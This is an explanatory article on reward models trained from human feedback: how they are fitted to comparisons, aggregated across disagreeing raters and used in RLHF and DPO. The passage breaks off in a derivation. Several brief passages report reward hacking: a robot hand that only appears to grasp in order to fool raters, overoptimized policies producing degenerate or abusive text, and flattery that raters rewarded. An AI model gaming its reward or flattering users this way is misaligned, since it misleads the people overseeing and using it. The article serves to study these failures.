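# Reward models trained from human feedback: how they are built, used and exploited

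## What a reward model is and what it does in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like that response. Developers fit it to many thousands of human judgments, then use its scores to train a second model, which is the one the public uses. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the early 2020s it became the standard way to turn a language model, which by itself only continues a text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

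In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The program being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, a policy is a probability distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. The reward is easy to define in chess, where the rules determine who won, but no such rule exists for scoring a summary of a letter or advice to someone who has just lost a job.

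### Why anyone learns a reward

Nobody can write "a good answer" as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. An engineer can write a rough version, but the robot then optimizes that version and may score very well without producing anything a person would call a scrambled egg.

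People can recognize a good result, so one alternative is to have a person assign the rewards, but training requires too many for this to be practical. When OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, the run took a million attempts, each of which needed a score, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. At a minute per summary, scoring them would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and the next run would need a new set of scores. The team instead collected 64,832 comparisons, each a person's judgment of which of two summaries of the same post was better, and used a reward model fitted to those comparisons to score summaries during training, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

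In the best-known early demonstration, Christiano's group from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip and land upright. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy practiced against the reward model's current scores, and the person kept comparing new clips of the practice. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, during which it accumulated some 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

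The researchers made that last judgment themselves, about a robot they had trained. Their stronger evidence comes from tasks that had a true reward, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were weaker on Atari games. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy learned a lot on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

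### The three steps, with one prompt

For language models, the procedure has three steps, which can be illustrated with a Reddit post that OpenAI published. A 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. Summary A says that he wants to do gymnastics and is asking if 28 is too old. Summary B adds that it would be his first time and that he lives in San Jose. The post and summaries are real, but the numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

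**A starting model.** Developers take a language model trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples people wrote, in this case posts with their summaries. The model can then write passable summaries. Suppose that for the gymnastics post it writes summary A half the time and summary B the other half. The developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference policy.

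**A reward model fitted to comparisons.** A rater reads the post and both summaries and picks B. Other raters do the same for thousands of other posts. The reward model usually begins as a copy of the starting model, except that its last layer puts out a single score where the original put out a next word. Training then adjusts it until its scores fit the raters' choices. The link between scores and choices is an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which only the difference between two scores matters:

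$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 73%. A difference of 3 would raise it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win.

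**A policy optimized on the scores.** From here on no human judges anything. The policy, which also begins as a copy of the starting model, draws a post and writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this would drive B's share toward 100%. More generally it would drive the policy toward whatever text happens to score highest, however odd. So developers subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used this reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

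$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the response is under the current policy $\pi$ with how likely it was under the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Its unit, when the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat. If the policy has moved from writing B half the time to writing it 73% of the time, the divergence is

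$$0.73 \ln\frac{0.73}{0.5} + 0.27 \ln\frac{0.27}{0.5} \approx 0.11 \text{ nats.}$$

For this tiny example one can work out exactly where training should settle, given that B scores one point more than A:

| Penalty strength β | Share of B after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.69 |

The divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats here because the starting model already wrote B half the time. It grows large when the policy often writes something the starting model rarely wrote. If B's probability had risen from 1% to 99%, the divergence would be 4.5 nats. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

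A policy can also be trained from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The table follows from a known formula, in which the best policy under the penalty gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, inverted this formula to recover the scores from the policy. In the first row of the table, $\ln(0.73/0.5) - \ln(0.27/0.5)$ comes to 1, the difference in score between B and A (the rescaling factor is the same for both summaries and cancels). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, substitutes this expression for the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It keeps the same assumption about how people choose and the same pull toward the reference policy, but drops the separate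 reward model and the stage in which the policy writes new responses and gets them scored. On models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), DPO did as well as the three-step procedure or better on summarization and short dialogues.

### From paired comparisons to chatbots

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying statistical model in 1952 as a way to rank items using only the results of paired comparisons. The 2017 work on robots and Atari games combined it with neural networks and reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. Raters chose the best of four responses, and a KL penalty limited drift from the original model.

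A summarization project in 2020 provided evidence that training with a reward model was worth the extra effort. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written summaries of the same posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained with a reward model wrote longer summaries and raters tended to prefer those. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference for the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter version fell from about 70% to 65%.

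OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for the starting model, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which used no human labels. To get more comparisons from each prompt, they had a contractor rank between four and nine responses and counted every pair in the ranking. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the model it trained had 175 billion. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By January 2022 the InstructGPT models were the default on OpenAI's interface for developers. OpenAI described this in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*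 (2022) as the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

### Where reward models stand in 2026

Automatic checks have since replaced reward models for many tasks. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in code it can run the tests, so there is no need to predict a rater's judgment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatically checked rewards are now standard in both fields and allow much longer training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, explains that a checking program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a reward model is an approximation whose errors optimization tends to exploit.

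But no program can check a short story or a counselor's reply to a patient, so developers still train on learned preferences for such tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a reward model trained on pairwise preferences for tasks without a checkable answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model is itself a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rule-based rewards and learned scorers. Some developers have replaced preference models with written lists of criteria that another language model applies. Baldo and colleagues object that such a list rewards only what its writers thought to include, while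 comparisons can reflect preferences that nobody has managed to spell out. Their objection seems right, but it supports relying on people's judgments, which a reward model only estimates.

### Three gaps between a high score and a good response

Raters' judgments can differ from what is good, because raters can be wrong, hurried or easy to fool. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera. It only looked as if it were grasping, but the people watching approved. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that raters who had been asked only to make sure that summaries were accurate favored summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy. A reward model that matched the raters' judgment perfectly would have given the same result. Even careful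 raters express only their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

A reward model has to generalize from a limited sample of human judgments, and it gets some pairs wrong. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their contractors and left out the choices of the others. The models predicted the choices of the included contractors 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects human disagreement, since a single score cannot match both people's choices when they disagree about a pair.

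Raters can compare only the responses that exist when the data is collected. The policy then changes, and its later responses may be unlike any that were compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the Atari game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. For the gymnastics post, a policy that had been optimized too hard against its reward model (overoptimization) wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in abuse. Stronger language models still have this problem. In Baldo and colleagues' 2026 experiments on creative writing, the reward model's scores kept rising while an outside benchmark of writing quality fell, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had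 asked for. Training itself widens the gap between the compared responses and the policy's later ones, because each update moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, including those that score high only because the reward model is wrong about them.

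## Collecting human judgments and combining them into one target

Before developers can train a reward model, they must decide what to ask people, whom to ask, how to instruct them and what to do when their answers conflict. In both the summarization project and InstructGPT, two raters who saw the same pair of responses disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Combining their judgments into a single score per response requires resolving those disagreements, and the method used can change which response the policy writes.

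### What to ask

Raters who choose the better of two responses don't need to share a scale. If they give marks from 1 to 7 instead, one person's 5 may be another person's 3. But marks can show that one response is much better than another, which a simple choice between them cannot. Ouyang and colleagues collected both. Their contractors marked overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts, but the team used these only to evaluate models and trained the reward model on rankings.

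A ranking of $K$ responses contains one comparison for every pair, which makes

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons in all. For InstructGPT's rankings of 4 to 9 responses, that is between 6 and 36. These are not 36 independent judgments, though. A contractor who misreads one response out of nine can get eight comparisons wrong at once. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it matched the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. They got better results by feeding in each ranking as a unit.

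The cheapest format is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in the product, which costs the developer almost nothing. The ratings come from the people who asked the questions, but they see only one response and can't compare it with another. A thumbs-down may mean that the response was bad, or that it was the best available answer but not one the user wanted to hear.

### Whom to ask, and how many times

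The instructions given to paid raters become part of the target. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers gave the labeling company written guidance and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Ouyang and colleagues answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions.

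Selecting raters carefully does not remove disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, tested 50 native English speakers with university degrees on ten easy pairs, kept 16 of them, and then collected four judgments per item. Agreement still ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task. In the InstructGPT project, contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for contractors hired without one.

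Having more raters judge each item helps somewhat. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with the researchers on 72% of pairs, while the most common answer among three raters agreed with them on 77%. Using three raters takes three times the labor, and because of the cost, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were judged by only one contractor.

These figures don't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. If every pair has a right answer and each rater misses it one time in six, two raters will agree about 72% of the time, and a majority of three will match a fourth person about 78% of the time, close to what Stiennon's group observed. The rates would be the same if nobody made mistakes but, on every pair, one person in six sincerely preferred the other response. Error probably explains much of the disagreement about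 summaries of Reddit posts. It is a much less plausible explanation for disagreement about advice on religion or politics, where people want different things.

### Who is missing when users volunteer

Feedback buttons collect judgments only from people who use the product and care enough to press them. They miss people who have given up on the product and people who are affected by the system but don't use it. Users who don't notice an error may well give the response a thumbs-up. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed to the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

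Ouyang and colleagues describe several of these gaps in their own data. Most of their prompts came from customers of OpenAI's developer interface. The company admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward its networks. The customers often built products for other people, whose interests could differ from theirs. For example, a customer may want users to spend as long as possible on a platform, which the users may not want. The contractors who did the judging were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they couldn't see the context in which a prompt was written.

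*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns not to mention it.

Voting ignores how much each student gains or loses, and it can also undercount the poorer students. Suppose that 80 of 100 students find the grant information a nuisance and lose 1 point each, while the other 20, who are poorer, gain 50 points each. Including the information gains students 9.2 points on average, but it loses the vote 80 to 20. If the poorer students also give feedback half as often, it loses 80 to 10. The company can correct the undercount by recruiting more poor students or counting their votes double,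 but no amount of recruiting will make a vote record how much the voter stands to gain.

### One set of judgments, three results

Developers can combine conflicting judgments in three main ways: take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winners, pool every individual judgment into one dataset, or fit a separate model for each person or group. These methods are effectively voting rules, and researchers have analyzed them using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three possible answers. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green.

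| Pair | Votes | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 to 0 | Red |
| Blue against red | 3 to 2 | Blue |
| Blue against green | 3 to 2 | Blue |

A majority vote on each pair ranks blue first, because blue beats both of its rivals. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this common preprocessing step amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. The rule treats a 5-to-0 result and a 3-to-2 result alike.

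Pooling the votes preserves the margin of each comparison, so red leads with 7 votes (5 against green and 2 against blue), followed by blue with 6 and green with 2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all fifteen votes gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. A policy trained on those scores with a weak KL penalty will nearly always answer red, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

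With a separate model for each group, the two people who prefer red get red and the three who prefer blue get blue. But this requires knowing which group each person belongs to, both when collecting the votes and when answering.

Pooling is the usual choice, partly by default. When each pair has only one rater, there is no majority to take.

### Why pooling ranks responses by Borda score

Red wins because a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled judgments ranks responses by their Borda scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda elects the candidate with the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity behind the Bradley-Terry result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

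The argument takes three steps. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Raising red's score a little makes the votes that red won more probable and the votes it lost less probable. At the best fit these effects cancel, and the algebra shows that they cancel exactly when the model's predicted number of wins for red equals the actual number:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} n_{yz}\,\sigma(r_y - r_z) = \text{wins of } y$$

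Here $n_{yz}$ is the number of votes on the pair $y$ and $z$. For red, the left side is $5 \times (0.82 + 0.58) = 7$.

The same condition holds for every response. If people have compared every pair equally often, and we count each response's comparison with itself as half a win, then all responses face the same opponents. A response's predicted number of wins against those opponents rises with its score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by wins.

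The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a score for each response that can vary independently of the others, and opponents drawn from one common distribution. It also needs a small penalty on large scores, or some other guarantee that the best fit is finite, since a response that wins every vote would otherwise get an infinite score. Real reward models satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. The biggest departure is that one network scores everything, so changing the score of one response shifts others. Halpern and colleagues prove that when a reward model is linear in a fixed set of features, the best fit for some populations scores one response below another even though everyone prefers the first, because misranking that pair lets the model fit others better. An unrestricted fit never does this. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing what pooling tends to produce before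 the network adds its own errors.

Even in the ideal case, the result depends on which alternatives people see. In the five-person example, red outscores blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, so removing green puts blue ahead even if nobody's opinion of red or blue changes. This matters in practice because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though someone then has to define how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

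Borda voting also rewards tactical answers. If blue's three supporters falsely rank green above red, red's count falls to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think red is the wrong answer because they hold that a majority's first choice should win. But two people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. Borda favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. That may be what a company wants from an assistant with a very large public, though it risks making the responses bland. Deciding between red and blue on the merits would require knowing how much each person cares.

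### What comparisons leave out

The same rankings can come from people who value the answers very differently. An answer's utility is what it is worth to a particular person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the three blue supporters value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two people value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red's average utility is then 0.94 and blue's is 0.6. If instead the three value blue at 1 and red at 0.1, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0.9, blue averages 0.96 and red 0.46. The votes are identical in both cases if people always choose the answer they prefer.

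Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does find the response with the highest average utility when individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every response, as they would if disagreement were just noise. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because people are far more sharply divided over the grant information than over ordinary advice. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, however many comparisons it has.

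Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this can cost. They adapted the idea of distortion from voting theory:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility obtained}}$$

A method's distortion is the worst value of this ratio over all possible populations, so 1 is perfect and 2 means people may get half what they could have had. In their model, each person chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. Someone who values two responses at $u$ and $v$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\eta(u - v))$, where a larger $\eta$ makes choices more consistent.

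If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

once there are many possible responses. The proof hides a valuable response among worthless ones. Let $\eta$ be 10, and let 4.8% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few who love A choose it almost every time, and the many who are nearly indifferent vote against it only slightly more often than chance. The numbers balance so that A wins half its comparisons, and so does every other response. Nothing in the data distinguishes A, yet its average utility is about 0.048 against 0.0095 for the rest, five times as much.

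Without a KL penalty, RLHF becomes the Borda rule, for which Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of that lower bound.

| Consistency $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Floor for every method | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent voters make the distortion worse because their choices reveal less about how much better one response is than another. If a person picks the better response only 60% of the time, we can infer that the difference is small, but if they always pick it, we learn only which response they prefer. Borda's true distortion lies somewhere between the two columns, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice the floor.

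When RLHF uses the usual KL limit to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. The same is true of direct preference optimization, which is equivalent in this model. The example has three responses, A, B and C. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which most people love, so the scores of A and B depend on how often they beat C. A is mildly useful to the majority but almost always loses to C. B is useless to the majority but perfect for a tiny minority, whose votes make it win slightly more often, so B scores higher than A. This does no harm if the policy can write C. But if the reference policy almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps the trained policy close to it, the choice is between A and B, and training picks B, the worse one. When the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

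A follow-up paper, also co-written by Haghtalab, made this result look much less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the reference policy generates. Without a mismatch, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the floor. A mismatch makes some extra loss unavoidable, but that loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from the supervised models it started from, so it was close to the case without a mismatch. A developer who uses existing comparisons of another model's responses has less assurance that the loss will be small.

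### Remedies for disagreement

One proposal is to drop the single score and keep the pairwise votes. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats, on average, in a vote between one response drawn from each. In the five-person example it gives blue with certainty, because blue beats every other color. It can also randomize. If Ana ranks red, blue, green, Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red, then majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. The maximal lottery gives each color a probability of one third. A Bradley-Terry fit would give all three the same score, so random variation in training could decide which color ranks first.

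Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model this way. Developers fit a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and train the policy to compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion equals the floor, with or without a KL limit and however the pairs were drawn. In theory, this is an advantage over RLHF, but it doesn't help a minority with a lot at stake. In the Pell Grant example, a majority prefers the response that leaves the grant out, so the maximal lottery always picks that response.

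Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting the spread of opinion as well as the average. In one version of their method, each response gets a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters judging helpfulness and the other half from raters judging harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of variation that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and it fell to 0.53 for the mixture. So the method detected that the labels followed two different standards.

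The predicted spread can be used to rank responses more cautiously. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, cut this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The gain came from the pessimism, since the same models did slightly worse than the ordinary one when responses were ranked by their average scores. Pessimism suits this case because a dangerous response should be rejected even if it is helpful. Where people merely have different tastes, it would tend to suppress distinctive responses.

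The most direct remedy is to give different groups of users different responses. Assistants with user accounts have some information about each user, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to train one policy that responds differently to different groups. Treating each group separately becomes hard when groups overlap, because ten yes-or-no memberships can make 1,024 combinations, most with hardly any data. The paper's algorithm keeps one distribution over responses per group, blends those of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. It reaches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged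 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with a single distribution for everyone. Both numbers are small compared with the theoretical worst cases, though choosing among four coffees is a mild test. The method also needs someone to specify the groups in advance, and it needs each user's memberships when it responds.

When nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, collecting more information from each rater can make up for some of the loss. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one in which half love a response and half hate it, since both split evenly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that developers need three-way preferences in such cases. Halpern and colleagues report similar results for two comparisons per person, under some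 conditions on how preferences are structured, and mention the time a rater takes to decide as another clue to how strongly the rater feels. InstructGPT's rankings already contained several linked judgments by one person, but pooling discards the link.

### Where the voting analogy breaks down

All of these theorems treat a prompt as a small election with a known list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how practice differs. An election has a fixed set of voters who can each rank every candidate, but raters may not represent the public, each sees a tiny fraction of the responses, and no one controls which raters judge which responses. The set of possible responses is also effectively infinite. Finally, an election only needs to pick a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that no one has ever judged.

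Some standards from voting theory can be adapted to reward models. Unanimity requires that a response everyone prefers should score higher. Dai and Fleisig extend this to unseen responses and people outside the rater pool, and they similarly adapt majority preference. They consider tactical voting less of a concern than in elections, because a rater who lies about one pair has little control over a score that must cover many others. This is reasonable for a lone rater, but less so for an organized group of users who coordinate their feedback.

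Their main point is that a reward model does two jobs, reconciling people who disagree and extending their judgments to new text, and that RLHF research had focused almost entirely on the second. The voting theorems focus on the first. Gölz and colleagues, for instance, analyze one prompt at a time and set aside how judgments on one prompt carry over to another. The two jobs are hard to separate in real datasets, where usually only one rater has judged each pair. Raters with opposite tastes seldom judge the same pair, so their disagreement appears as conflicting labels on prompts that are merely similar. How the network groups similar prompts therefore also affects which raters' votes are combined.

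## Training the reward model on comparisons

The network that groups prompts in this way is usually a language model with a new last layer. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one, known as its hidden state. In the usual design, the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

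Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of response $y$ to prompt $x$. It can reflect the whole text because the network computes it from all the preceding tokens as well. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ along with the rest of the network. The same layer can also produce a number at each earlier token, but the standard recipe discards those numbers, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. The whole response therefore gets a single score, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

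Developers start from a language model because comparisons are scarce. The summarization project had 64,832 comparisons, which were enough to teach a network what summaries people like only if it already handled English. A larger starting model is not always better. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward models at 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

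### From a choice to a loss

Training requires a loss, a number that is low when the scores fit the raters' choices and high when they don't. The Bradley-Terry model gives each choice a probability, and if the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these. The best scores make that product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximization into a minimization, so each comparison contributes

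$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected.

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the rater had picked the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

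The gradient tells the training algorithm how to change the network's parameters $\theta$. Writing $d$ for the score gap,

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the probability the model assigned to the rater choosing the rejected response. It is 0.31 in the example and would be 0.69 if the two scores were swapped. Badly misranked pairs therefore get the strongest correction, and pairs the model already ranks correctly with high confidence get almost none.

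The other factor depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that for the last layer this factor equals the distance between the two hidden states. A refusal and an answer to the same harmful request are far apart, while two programs that differ by one bug are close together, so the programs get a weaker correction even if the model is equally wrong about both pairs. In RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and produced the smallest updates. To fix this, the researchers divide each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average. They tested this on two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning category. A larger network might already separate such pairs better, leaving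 less to gain.

### What a score gap means

Suppose many raters judge the same pair and 73% choose A. The average loss is

$$-0.73\ln\sigma(d) - 0.27\ln\sigma(-d)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.73$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where the predicted probability equals the observed share. That happens at $d = \ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1.0$, whatever the two responses are about. Even at this best fit the average loss is 0.58, because the model cannot predict which raters will dissent.

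So the gap reflects how consistently raters choose A, not how much better A is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements: fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the improved response in each case, so both improvements produce the same large gap. If the policy can't make both, nothing in the data favors the medical one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such choices can always find the model its developer would prefer. The problem would remain even if all raters agreed, because it concerns trade-offs between prompts, not between people.

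One study proposes asking raters how much they would pay to get the better response. It collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who took roughly 6–10% longer per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices, and it did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Some of the reduction in error may come from a difference in units, since a model trained only on choices isn't trained to express the gap between two responses in money. The payments were also hypothetical.

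For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores inside the loss, based on how strongly the rater preferred one response, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If a rater gives one response 5 points and the other 2, the margin can be 3, so the model's scores must be 3 points further apart to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. This is some evidence that coarse ratings of strength add little in practice, though they carry less information than an amount of money.

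The Bradley-Terry model also requires score gaps to add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. People may not choose this way, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limits, along with two others: it doesn't allow ties, and it gives a response the same score whatever the response is compared with.

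### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Only differences in score enter the loss, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the short proof. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, then

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

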